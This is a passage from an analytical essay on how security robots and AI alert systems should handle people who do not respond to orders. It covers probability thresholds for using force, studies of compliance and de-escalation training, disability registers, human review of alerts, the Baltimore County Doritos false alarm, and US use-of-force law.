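| Response to the sign | Hostile | Cannot receive speech | Able and willing | Probability of hostility |
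|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | 7 | 274 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Does not follow it | 66 | 69 | almost 0 | 49% |

If the robot plays a fourth spoken order instead, 391 of the 417 people ignore it, and each of those 391 still has about a 17% probability of being hostile.

The *value of information* is how much a test improves a decision on average, judged before anyone knows the result. A test has value only if at least one possible result would change what the robot does.

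Suppose the robot has to choose between calling the police and leaving the person alone. Calling the police on a harmless person does one unit of harm, and failing to call them about a hostile person does two. Calling then makes sense only if the probability of hostility is above one third. Of the 417 people, 73 (17.5%) are hostile, so the robot should leave them all alone, which does about 146 units of harm.

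With the sign, the robot leaves alone the people who follow it and calls the police about those who don't. Leaving alone the hostile people who follow the sign causes nearly 15 units of harm, and calling the police about the harmless people who don't causes nearly 69. The total is about 83, which is about 63 less than without the sign. The fourth spoken order prevents no harm. Of the few people who leave after hearing it, 29% are hostile, and of those who stay, 17% are. Both figures are below the one-third threshold for calling the police, so the robot would leave everyone alone whether they left or stayed.

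The sign is this useful only if it reaches enough of the people who cannot receive speech. If it reached 30% of them instead of 80%, ignoring it would raise the probability of hostility to just 21%, and the sign would be no more useful than the fourth order. Showing the sign would also not affect the robot's decision if missing a hostile person were more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm, because the robot should then call the police even about people who followed it.

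Repeating the sign would add as little as repeating the order. The harmless people who missed the sign need something different, such as a guard who walks over to them.

There is also little reason to save the sign for last. If the robot had shown it with the first spoken order, most of the people who could not hear would have left before the threats began. The main drawback is that light and noise together would overwhelm some people, so the sign should be steady and the voice quiet.

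### Instructions without speech

Text is the easiest alternative to speech, but *Using the Pepper Robot to Support Sign Language Communication* (2025) calls it only a partial solution for deaf people. Many of them have a sign language as their first language and read the local written language, their second, less easily. Text also fails people who can't read or who read a different language. Pictures avoid these problems for simple orders such as "leave this way", but it is hard to draw an order like "put down what you are holding and wait for the guard".

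Lights are good for getting attention but poor for explaining what to do. A person who has never seen the robot before can't know whether yellow means "wait" or "move back". Bright beams can dazzle people, as they did Brady Mistic in Colorado, and lights that flash more than about three times a second can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. A designer can use a slowly flashing light to draw someone's eyes to a screen that explains what to do.

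A few research robots can sign. The Pepper project tested how far a commercial humanoid robot could produce Italian Sign Language. *SignBot* (2025) describes a system that converts recordings of human signing into movements for a humanoid robot, and also translates a person's signs and composes a reply. Its developers demonstrated it in simulation and on real robots.

For giving an order, a video of a human signer would do most of what a signing robot could, more cheaply and probably more clearly. Understanding the reply is harder and more valuable. Jonathan Meister and John Kelley could both have explained themselves in sign language if the officers had understood it. But even a fluent robot has to use the right sign language, and the person has to be looking at it. It also has to stay back and avoid shining a lamp in the person's face, so that they have room and light to sign.

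### How people respond to robots that give orders

People often disobey robots without hostile intent. In a field test in Australia, a two-armed robot stood in front of a building's exit on two Sunday afternoons and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. When it spoke and held a sign saying the exit was closed, 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. When it had no sign but rose up and spread its arms at people who kept coming, 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, or to the missing sign rather than the raised arms. Still, two in five people who only wanted to go outside ignored a robot that was meant to intimidate them.

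What the robot asks for matters a great deal. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) recruited 46 people at a university, showed them videos of two robots giving instructions, and asked whether they would comply and why. One robot was a small box on wheels, and the other was larger and partly human in shape.

| Instruction | Would obey the small robot | Would obey the larger robot |
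|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the fire assembly point | 79% | 93% |
| Put your ID on my back | 38% | 25% |
| Unplug that faulty robot's cable | 88% | 66% |

Most people who refused to hand over their ID worried about what would happen to it, which is a sensible reason to refuse a strange robot. In the fire scenario, some doubted that the robot could lead them to safety. They were responding to a video, and people may behave differently when a real alarm rings.

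In a second test, Weerawardhana and colleagues asked 50 people online which assurance would best persuade them to comply. For the fire, people most often ranked a plain repetition of the instruction first. For the ID check, they most often chose an explanation of how the robot had selected people. So a robot that asks for something intrusive should probably explain itself once, even though a short order is easier to follow in an emergency.

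Arming a robot may make people slower to respond. *Robot Peacekeepers*, from the US defence information centre HDIAC, describes three years of experiments in which an armed robot approached people buying goods from 18 stalls in a virtual market and demanded personal belongings. The first year involved 153 people from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and the later work involved 140 from the first three countries. American and Chinese participants generally complied most often. Most people took longer to decide when the robot carried pepper spray instead of a Taser, had lethal weapons as backup or looked more like a machine. An armed robot should therefore have a longer timeout than an unarmed one, though a designer worried about danger might well give it a shorter one.

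The evidence on tone and authority is less consistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites one experiment in which people complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority, and another in which people were influenced more by whichever teammate had authority, human or robot. It also cites a finding that people comply more when the robot's tone matches the seriousness of the task. *Politeness Counts* (2022) reports four experiments, using pictures and animations of guards, in which politeness strongly affected what people thought of a guard. This is a reason to be polite, but a good impression does not necessarily mean that people will comply.

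Robots have more difficulty getting people to comply in real public spaces than in animations. Schneider, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Ignoring Me!*, started from earlier findings that people ignore robots that tell them off. Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, in *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, modelled their robot on human guards partly because it is hard to get people to accept a robot's instructions.

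Noncompliance is weaker evidence of hostility when some people refuse for harmless reasons. If 3% of the people in the worked example were harmless refusers who ignored orders and signs as often as attackers do, the probability of hostility after an ignored sign would be 20% instead of 49%. If 10% were, it would be 8%. A robot can use a sign to identify people who did not hear the order, but not to tell whether someone dislikes taking orders from a robot or is about to attack. To find that out, it has to ask why they are staying or watch what they do.

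These experiments compare robots, tones of voice and nationalities, but they don't compare disabled people with others, so they give no basis for the 20% failure rate assumed for the sign. A manufacturer could measure that rate fairly easily by paying deaf people, people with intellectual disabilities and people who don't speak the local language to walk past the robot.

### What happens when police slow down

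Police trainers have tried to get officers to do several of the things in the first table. The best-known programme is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), which the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, developed in 2016. It deals with people who are behaving erratically and do not have a gun, which would include Magdiel Sanchez, Victor Perez and Clare Nowland. Officers learn to recognise a crisis, listen, take a "tactical pause" to plan, and keep enough distance to react if the person moves.

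Louisville, Kentucky, trained 1,049 officers in ICAT, a form of de-escalation training, between February and November 2019. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) evaluated it in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*. They used a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which every group eventually gets the training and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The researchers sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomized the order in which the groups were trained. From January 2018 to April 2020, they tracked the number of people against whom officers used force, and the numbers of civilians and officers hurt.

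After officers received de-escalation training, use of force fell by 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%, beyond what changes in arrests could explain. CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a US Justice Department review that rates the programme effective, reports that officers had used force on 458 people in 2018. At that level, a 28% reduction would mean nearly 130 fewer people subjected to force each year. The fall in officer injuries is just as important, because critics of such training argue that slowing down gets officers hurt.

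The trial has several weaknesses. Its counts of force come from official police reports, so officers who became less willing to report force would appear to use less of it. The counts also leave out control holds that injured nobody. Only three groups went into the random draw, so the result could be a coincidence. Louisville also changed its rules on traffic stops in August 2019, during the training, and force had already fallen from about 51 incidents a month to about 40 after earlier policy changes. Officers' improved attitudes towards people in crisis faded within months, and the last group was followed for only about five months.

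A second trial supports the result but suggests a smaller effect. Indianapolis trained 1,563 officers in a shortened eight-hour version without practice scenarios. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%. Most of the reduction lasted 18 months. But arrests also fell by 15.3%, and officers who arrest fewer people have fewer occasions to use force. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that the training itself reduced force by between 5% and 19.6%. Officer injuries did not change significantly, so slowing down apparently neither protected nor endangered officers.

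A review by Engel and Cherkauskas found eight reasonably rigorous studies of how de-escalation training affects officers in the field. The studies covered six programmes, and only ICAT and one other reduced force. A Cincinnati course based on ICAT had no measurable effect. In Virginia Beach, officers used the communication skills they had learned, but force did not fall. Engel also led the evaluations in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati, so much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, though it is reassuring that they published the failure in Cincinnati.

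The other successful programme is closer to the procedure described here, because it trains officers to look for other explanations of what a person is doing. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) report in *A Cognitive View of Policing* that it reduced force and discretionary arrests in Chicago while officers stayed as active as before. Engel and Cherkauskas report that 2,070 officers took part in a randomised trial, the training lasted 16 hours over four sessions, and use of force fell by 23%. Days off for injuries on duty fell by 48%, though officers can also get hurt in ways unrelated to force.

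These trials tested whole courses, so they can't show whether waiting, keeping distance or looking for explanations produced the results. A general promise to de-escalate isn't enough either. In Oklahoma City, where police shot Sanchez, a study of more than 1,300 force reports found that supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of them. Officers often talked from a safe position but seldom moved back or disengaged, as the Sanchez family's lawyer said the officers in that case should have done. A machine's log should record the distance the machine kept and the channels it tried, because an entry reading "de-escalation attempted" doesn't show which steps it took.

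### Registers and badges

A disability register would let a machine skip some of this investigation. The officers who shot Victor Perez, for example, could have learned from a note against his address that he didn't speak. People can also carry the information themselves. Staff at many airports and shops recognise a green lanyard with sunflowers as a sign that the wearer has a disability that may not be obvious.

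An address note is useful for a planned visit to a home but doesn't help with a stranger in a car park. To look somebody up there, a robot would first have to identify them, probably by their face, and it would have to do this to everybody to find the few people on the list. If the list leaked, a burglar could use it to find residents who can't hear a window break. Many people would reasonably refuse to give a private security company their diagnosis. Sharing some diagnoses could also backfire, since an officer who reads "schizophrenia" may arrive more frightened than one who reads nothing.

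Badges remove the need for the database but have to be visible. Eyad al-Hallaq was reportedly wearing one when he was killed. A camera may miss a lanyard in the dark or under a coat, and an attacker can buy one.

The more serious problem is that as more people register, an unregistered deaf man looks more suspicious, although he has done nothing different. If 10% of the people in the worked example who cannot receive speech have registered, and the robot leaves them alone, the probability of hostility among the remaining people who ignore three orders rises slightly, from 17.5% to 19%. If 90% have registered, it rises to 67%. A cruder system that treats anyone without a flag as able to hear would assign the unregistered deaf man an even higher probability of hostility.

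Many people will always be missing from the list, including tourists, people wearing headphones and people who don't yet know they have dementia. Donald Burgess was delirious because of an infection, which nobody registers in advance. Others will stay off the list because they are ashamed or don't trust the police, and people should not have to tell a robot's owner about their health to be safe from it.

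A designer can deal with part of this problem by having the machine slow down when a person has a flag and draw no conclusion from the absence of one. This ignores some evidence, since unregistered people are slightly more likely to be hostile, but it keeps disclosure voluntary in practice. The register can also hold instructions instead of diagnoses, such as "use text" or "wait two minutes for an answer". For strangers, a large button on the robot marked "I need more time" would serve much of the same purpose without requiring a name or medical history, and the woman with the dead battery could use it too.

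## Deciding when to act and who decides

Some people will not respond even after a robot has shown a sign, waited and asked for a nod. The robot will then have only a rough probability that each of them is hostile. Whether that estimate is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Call the probability of hostility *p*. Let *F* be the harm of acting against somebody harmless (a false alarm) and *M* the harm of leaving a hostile person alone (a miss). If the robot acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected harm is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

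p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the robot should act only when the probability of hostility is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

F depends on what the robot does, so each response has its own threshold. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | F to M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Send a guard to ask what is wrong | 1 to 100 | 1% |
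| Use force when an attacker could kill three bystanders | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Use force when an attacker could kill one bystander | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Use force when moving back would prevent nine-tenths of the danger | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Use force to protect a car part | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In the worked example, people who ignored three spoken orders had a 17.5% chance of being hostile. That chance easily justifies sending a guard but does not justify force in any of these situations.

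Being able to wait or retreat raises the threshold, the probability of a threat needed to justify acting, because M, the harm from wrongly holding back, should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. Suppose a man with a knife is facing a guard, and wrongly holding back would be as bad as wrongly acting (F). If the guard can avoid nine-tenths of the danger by stepping behind a door, M falls to a tenth of F and the threshold rises from 50% to 91%. If the man is standing over a child instead, waiting or retreating would not reduce the danger, so the threshold stays at 50%.

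When only property is at risk, *p* is the probability that the person is a thief, and the formula leaves out the harm that force does to a real thief. If we count that harm, *H*, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + M − H). An electric shock that might kill somebody is worse than the loss of a catalytic converter, so H is larger than M and the threshold is above 100%. On this view, even certainty would not justify the shock. Somebody might reply that thieves accept the risk when they steal, but the robot would still need to be 99% sure that the person is a thief, and the person's silence is not enough evidence for that.

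A high threshold for using force does not help if the estimated probability of hostility is wrong. The merged model, which treats each ignored order as independent evidence, put that probability at 92% after three orders. A robot using that model with a cautious 91% threshold would use force on all 417 people who ignored the orders, although 344 of them were harmless.

Who chooses the ratio also matters. A property owner suffers from the thefts but not from the false alarms, so an owner who alone sets the threshold for action will probably set it too low.

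### A machine has no life to defend

An officer who waits to find out whether a man has a knife may be stabbed. That risk is part of M, and it can lower the officer's threshold to 50% or less. A robot in the same position risks only the cost of repairs, so its threshold should be close to 100% if nobody else is in danger.

The law review article *Policing Police Robots* points out that American rules on police use of force assume an officer who fears for his life. It argues that if robots are merely property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. It also considers an exception for proportionate non-lethal force to save the robot from destruction. This exception would be bad for a robot that gives orders, because a frightened person may well try to push it away, and a deaf man who shoved it could then get a shock.

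A better objection is that somebody who overpowers an armed robot may take its gun, which would endanger everybody nearby. A designer can make the gun lock itself or, more simply, build the robot without a gun, so that it has none to protect.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because they could hold their fire for longer. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so it doesn't need to shoot before checking whether someone is a threat. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster, and they need not feel fear or anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. The survey also found that those who were angry were twice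 as likely to behave unethically.

Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example, the USS Vincennes, supports him fairly well, since the ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing.

The argument is strong for mistakes caused by fear, but calmness does not correct a mistaken rule. Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules in most of the checkpoint shootings that Gregory studied in Iraq. Robots and the merged model feel no fear, but a robot with the same rules might still have fired on the same drivers.

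It is also unclear whether a person operating a robot remotely would stay calm. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, written after Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot, argues that the operator still feels stress and that distance may make killing easier. It cites experiments on whether people would kill one person to save five. In these, 31% would push a man off a bridge, 59% would drop him using a switch, and 63% would use a switch from a distance.

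These figures are weak evidence that robots would make police more violent. Most of the difference comes from using a switch instead of pushing, and a police officer with a gun can already kill without touching anyone. Distance adds only four percentage points. A reader commented on the post that removing the operator from the scene also removes the pressure "to shoot before being shot", which none of the people in the experiments faced. That seems right, though an operator who feels safe may also be careless.

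### When somebody else is in danger

In *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (2016), Peter Asaro, a roboticist at the New School in New York, asks whether anybody should design robots that use violence on people. He accepts that a machine might recognise raised hands, but thinks it would be much harder for one to apply the rules on police force. He calls on researchers to stop designing such robots and to consider laws against them.

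In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Asaro says that officers who kill nearly always argue self-defense. "But a robot has no right to self-defense," he says, so he asks why it would be justified in using lethal force.

One argument for letting a robot use force is that it might be defending somebody else. If a man with a knife is walking towards a child, it makes no difference that the robot has no life to lose. A rule that San Francisco's board of supervisors initially approved in 2022 relied partly on this idea. According to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, it would have let police use robots for deadly force when members of the public or officers were in imminent danger of death and no other option would do. The city dropped the rule after a public backlash.

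Asaro's argument from self-defence therefore does not cover these cases, but he has two others that do. One, in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, is about how hard it is to recognise people who need special treatment, including deaf and blind people and those with canes or prosthetics. A machine can misjudge a threat to a bystander as easily as a threat to itself. The officer who shot Charles Kinsey, for example, was supposedly protecting him from an autistic man with a toy truck.

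The other concerns how rules spread. Asaro points out that American police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. He worries that a rare hostage rescue could similarly make armed robots routine. This is a serious worry about giving police such robots, but it does not show that using one to save a hostage would be wrong.

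Arkin's argument also changes when a bystander is in danger, because the bystander may be harmed if the robot holds fire. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin proposes that robots follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and take risks on behalf of civilians. A robot heavy enough to block a doorway could do this by driving between the man and the child. This protects the child even if the robot is unsure what the man intends, and it delays a harmless man by only a few seconds. It will not stop bullets aimed over the robot, or help if the man already has hold of the child.

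Who is in the person's path also matters. After police had got the staff out of a shop, Gerritt Vos ran out of it at a line of officers. If only robots had been in his path and everyone else had been behind cover, his charge would have threatened nobody, and the robots could have let him hit them.

Asaro and Arkin disagree mainly about research, which Asaro wants to stop and Arkin wants to continue in case it saves civilians. But Arkin supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He thought robots could outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and listed target recognition among the unsolved problems.

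Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, make the more modest proposal that police use robots to reduce face-to-face encounters between officers and the public, and so reduce opportunities for misconduct. Unarmed robots could do much of this.

For now, machines should probably protect bystanders by blocking, warning and calling for help, and leave violence to people. Under this policy, people will sometimes die whom an armed robot could have saved. But no one has shown that a machine can tell when violence would save someone and when it would be a mistake reliably enough to justify arming it.

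### Three policies on force

A manufacturer or police department that allows its autonomous systems to use force needs a policy on when noncompliance can justify it. The policy could be that noncompliance alone never justifies force, that force also requires a threatening act, or that noncompliance may be enough in a closed zone.

The rule that noncompliance alone never justifies force is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't specify what else the machine needs before using force. Almost any second reason would satisfy it. The rule would not have ruled out force against Colin Farmer or Eyad al-Hallaq, who both ignored shouts from police. Farmer was tasered while carrying a long object, and al-Hallaq was shot while carrying something that police thought looked like a pistol.

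Requiring a threatening act closes most of this gap. The act has to endanger a person within reach, such as by pointing a gun at them or closing in on them with a blade. Holding an object, running away, reaching into a pocket or hitting the robot would not count. This rule would have protected Farmer, who was walking away, and al-Hallaq, who was running away.

The worked example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 40% of the hostile people and 20% of the harmless people are carrying something the camera can't identify. Suppose also that 20% of the hostile people commit a threatening act, and that the software reports such an act for 0.2% of the harmless people.

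| What justifies force | People who face force | Harmless people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring three orders | 417 | 344 |
| Ignoring three orders and carrying an unidentified object | 98 | 69 |
| Ignoring three orders and committing a threatening act | 15 | 1 |

The strictest rule leaves 58 hostile people alone, but they have not threatened anyone yet. The robot can keep watching them, and a guard can be on the way.

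Noncompliance is still useful evidence under this rule. With a 1% base rate, a threatening act alone would put the probability of hostility at about 50%. If the act follows three ignored orders, the probability is 95%. The 95% figure assumes that the software rarely mistakes a harmless movement for an attack. If it made that mistake ten times as often, the figure would fall to 68%.

The rule does not settle every case. Victor Perez took a step towards police holding a knife in front of him, which many people would call threatening, but the officers were within reach only because they had run up to the fence. A policy should therefore also require the machine to move back first if it can do so without leaving anyone unprotected.

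A fence and a warning sign around a closed zone work much like another spoken order. They keep out people who are able and willing to comply, which is nearly everyone who understands them. But a person with dementia may walk past the sign as readily as an infiltrator does. The fence and sign therefore hardly change the ratio of hostile people to people who cannot understand. This weakens the best argument for treating a closed zone differently, which is that innocent people have no reason to be there.

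With the failure rates in the example, three ignored orders reach the 91% threshold for force only if hostile people outnumber those who cannot receive the order by about 12 to one. The ratio might be that high behind a locked steel door, since few people get through one by accident. But somebody there usually can't hurt anybody or leave, so the guards can wait.

A control room where an intruder could poison a city's water is a harder case, because M is so large that the formula could justify force at a very low probability. Before accepting that answer, a designer should multiply M by the chance that the intruder could do the damage, and ask whether cutting power to the controls would prevent it. If it would, a switch that cuts the power is a better safeguard for the zone than a gun.

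An organisation has to make the machine follow whichever policy it chooses. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could judge a robot's actions using written rules. With the best set of rules, the models' judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a ban on force shouldn't depend on a model interpreting a sentence correctly. Ordinary software can keep the weapon locked unless a separate system has detected a threatening act and a person has approved using the weapon.

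### People who pretend not to understand

An obvious objection to patience is that hostile people will exploit it. If a robot gives extra time to anyone who points to their ears to signal that they can't hear, a burglar will use the same gesture to gain time.

Some burglars would pretend to be deaf, but this would not add to the number of hostile people among those who ignored three orders. Suppose all 73 hostile people in the example pretend to be deaf, and all 343 people who really cannot receive the order signal that they can't. The chance that somebody giving the signal is hostile is still about 17.5%. If only half of the genuine group manages to signal, the chance rises to 30%, which is still far too low to justify force in most situations.

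A burglar who pretends to be deaf also gains very little if the robot gives him more time but no more access. The robot can keep its distance, leave the doors locked and send a guard, who will soon find out whether he can read a note. Until then, he has gained only a few minutes under observation. If he attacks somebody, his claim to be deaf no longer protects him, because the rule depends on what he does and not on whether he is disabled.

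An attacker who wants to get close is better off pretending to obey than pretending to be deaf, because a man who says "sorry" and walks towards the exit looks less suspicious than one who stands still and points to his ears. Designers should therefore worry more about feigned obedience than about feigned deafness, though a locked door helps with both.

Delay matters in a few places. If an attacker needs only 30 seconds to reach a crowd, a robot that waits a minute would act too late. A barrier that stops everybody would work better there than a quick judgement about who is pretending.

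Pretending to be disabled could also hurt disabled people, as feigned surrender hurts soldiers who later surrender sincerely. If guards keep meeting burglars who falsely claim to be deaf, they may stop believing anyone who says it. The organisation should record how these claims turn out, because one burglar who fooled the guards will stick in their memory more than 20 people who really couldn't hear.

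### Handing the decision to a person

Many manufacturers and armies promise that a human operator will make the final decision. This helps if the operator has the means and the time to get information the machine does not have.

A remote operator sees only what the system sends, which may be one camera angle and a label. The digital rights group EFF argues that an officer on the scene will generally have better information, and that armed police robots would therefore probably increase the use of excessive force. Even so, officers on the scene misjudged most of the people described earlier. But they could at least have heard the neighbours, which a remote operator can't do if the system doesn't send sound.

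The label affects how the operator interprets the picture. As with the alerts from talking cameras, "failed to comply with three orders" suggests that the man refused, even if he is deaf. "No response to three spoken messages, and no sign that he heard them" is slightly longer but much harder to misread.

The operator may also be unable to tell how the robot reached its conclusion, and *Policing Police Robots* warns that human involvement may mean little in that case. A current AI model can write an explanation, but that explanation may not give the real reason for its answer, so the operator is better off with the raw video and the machine's measurements.

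Time pressure can make human review meaningless. Suppose one operator supervises 20 robots and each sends an alert every 20 minutes. The operator then gets 60 alerts an hour and has a minute for each. If 1% of the alerts are real, a real one arrives about every 100 minutes, and an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time. Managers should therefore measure how operators handle test alerts as well as how often they are right.

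Operators can trust alerts too little or too much. They may ignore a real gun after seeing a hundred false alerts, or trust whatever alerts they receive because they have heard that the software filters out nearly all mistakes.

The system also needs a rule for an operator who does not answer. If it treats the operator's silence as approval, it repeats the mistake it makes with the deaf man. When a request goes unanswered, the system should keep watching and should never treat the lack of an answer as grounds for force.

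### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, an AI system flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice and had been eating Doritos. Police pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him, but found only the empty packet.

Allen had not disobeyed anybody. He said he put his hands in the air and followed the officers' orders, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile, quotes him as saying, "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?"

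Several people had reviewed the alert before the police came. The schools and police gave most of this timeline in a joint statement, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds the role of monitoring staff at Omnilert, which makes the software.

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Reviewed the alert and forwarded it |
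| 7:05 to 7:06 | The school system's director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police representative | Reviewed the images and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal, Kate Smith | Reported the original alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer | Arrived to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

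Human review worked. The three officials corrected the machine and Omnilert's own staff in about two minutes, but the correction did not reach the principal, who had received the alert separately.

According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general also found that Smith opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, which on a phone could hide the message that cancelled the alert. Smith noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had already cleared the grounds.

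According to an earlier report in The Banner, school staff get these alerts "for awareness", while the safety office decides whether to involve the police. There are good reasons to warn a principal about a possible gun, but each extra recipient may miss the cancellation. If a dozen people each have a one in 10,000 chance of missing it and calling the police, about one cancelled alert in 830 will still bring officers. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023.

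The information also got worse each time somebody passed it on. It began as an image of an uncertain object and ended as a report of a person with a weapon that left out the doubt and the cancellation. If Allen had been deaf or wearing headphones, armed officers expecting a gun would have been shouting orders at somebody who couldn't hear them.

Accounts of what triggered the alert differ slightly. The company blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. The inspector general cited Allen's hand movement, including its position and angle, and the object's reflectiveness. If hand position can trigger the software, it should be tested on people using sign language.

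The process worked for the first two minutes, when the software passed a possible threat to people for checking. Omnilert cited this step when it said the process had "functioned as intended". But the process as a whole failed, because it sent armed police even though the people who checked the alert had rejected it.

Four students sued the company, the county and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that everybody from Omnilert's staff to the police missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. That allegation is unfair to the three officials who cancelled the alert, though the statement acknowledges the cancellation.

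Whatever the score was, it would have been more useful alongside the system's record. Anyone who reads "90%" should also know how often alerts with that score have turned out to be real. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded needed the police. If both rates apply to the same flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed the police. The others were not all clear mistakes, since some involved replica guns or objects worth a second look.

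Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but could also cause it to miss real guns. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which a 16-year-old girl died, is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but missed the attacker's handgun. The court has not ruled on the claim.

The decision formula suggests separate thresholds for alerting a reviewer and sending the police. A false alert takes a trained reviewer a minute or two, so the software can flag objects even when the probability of a threat is very low. Sending armed officers to a group of teenagers is far more dangerous and needs much better evidence. Baltimore County's plan accounted for this difference, but a phone call from somebody outside the safety office bypassed the plan.

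The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing. Changing the alert itself would help even when people forget their training. Once a reviewer cancels an alert, the link everybody received could open on the word "CANCELLED", with the image behind it.

### What a handover message should contain

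A message that hands a decision to a guard, operator or police officer should keep what the machine observed separate from what it inferred. The recipient needs to know:

- what the machine told the person to do, in which language and through which channels, and whether there is any sign that the person received it
- what the person has done since, including movement, gestures, replies and partial compliance, with video and sound
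- what the machine thinks it detected, how often such detections have been right, and what else the object or movement could be
- who is in danger now, how far away they are, and whether they can move back
- what relatives, carers or other bystanders have said
- who has already reviewed the alert, what they decided and when
- what nobody has tried yet, and what the machine will do if the recipient does not answer

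A busy operator can't read all of this in ten seconds, so the message should start with the present danger and the current status of the alert. The rest can go below the video. The status has to update for everyone, including anyone who has forwarded the message.

For the woman in the car park, the message might read: "A woman is beside a car with its bonnet open. I have seen no weapon, and nobody else is nearby. She has not responded to three messages in English and may not have heard them. Please send someone to ask if she needs help."

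In Baltimore County, a message to the precinct could have said: "Software flagged an object in a student's hand at 7:04. Three safety officials checked the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06." An officer who read that would have had little reason to respond, let alone draw a gun.

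## What the law requires

In criminal law, ignoring an order is usually an offence only if the person knew about the order. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have borrowed from, a person who stays on private land commits criminal trespass if they know they have no right to be there and have had notice, such as a sign, a fence or "actual communication". The woman in the car park would be hard to convict if she never heard the robot and the owner had put up no sign.

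Whether police force is lawful depends far more on what the officer could reasonably believe than on what the person knew. If an officer shoots a deaf man for not obeying an order the man never heard, the man can be innocent of disobeying it and the officer may still have acted lawfully.

### How American courts judge police force

The US Supreme Court set the main test in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case that began when police misread a sick man's behaviour. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car. The friend explained that Graham was diabetic, but Graham ran round the car twice and briefly passed out, and a backup officer assumed he was drunk. Officers handcuffed him, and when he asked them to check his wallet for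 proof of his diabetes, one shoved his face against the bonnet. Graham had a broken foot by the time the first officer learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

The justices held that force must be "objectively reasonable" and named three factors: how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether they are "actively resisting arrest or attempting to evade arrest by flight". Courts apply these factors from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and ignore the actual officer's motives.

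The word "actively" helps people who don't respond, because many courts treat standing still or going limp as passive resistance, which justifies less force than fighting does. In *Vos*, the case of the man who ran at police from a 7-Eleven, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that how much force resistance can justify depends on "the factual circumstances underlying that resistance". So the reason for noncompliance can matter, but only as far as a reasonable officer could have known it. Jonathan Meister pulled his wrists free so that he could sign, and an officer who didn't know he was deaf could call that active resistance.

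Threat is the most important of the three factors, and the court required "objective factors" to support an officer's claim of fear. The same requirement should probably apply to a robot's report that someone is "92% likely to be hostile". Unless someone can point to what the camera recorded, the report is about as weak as an officer's statement that he was afraid.

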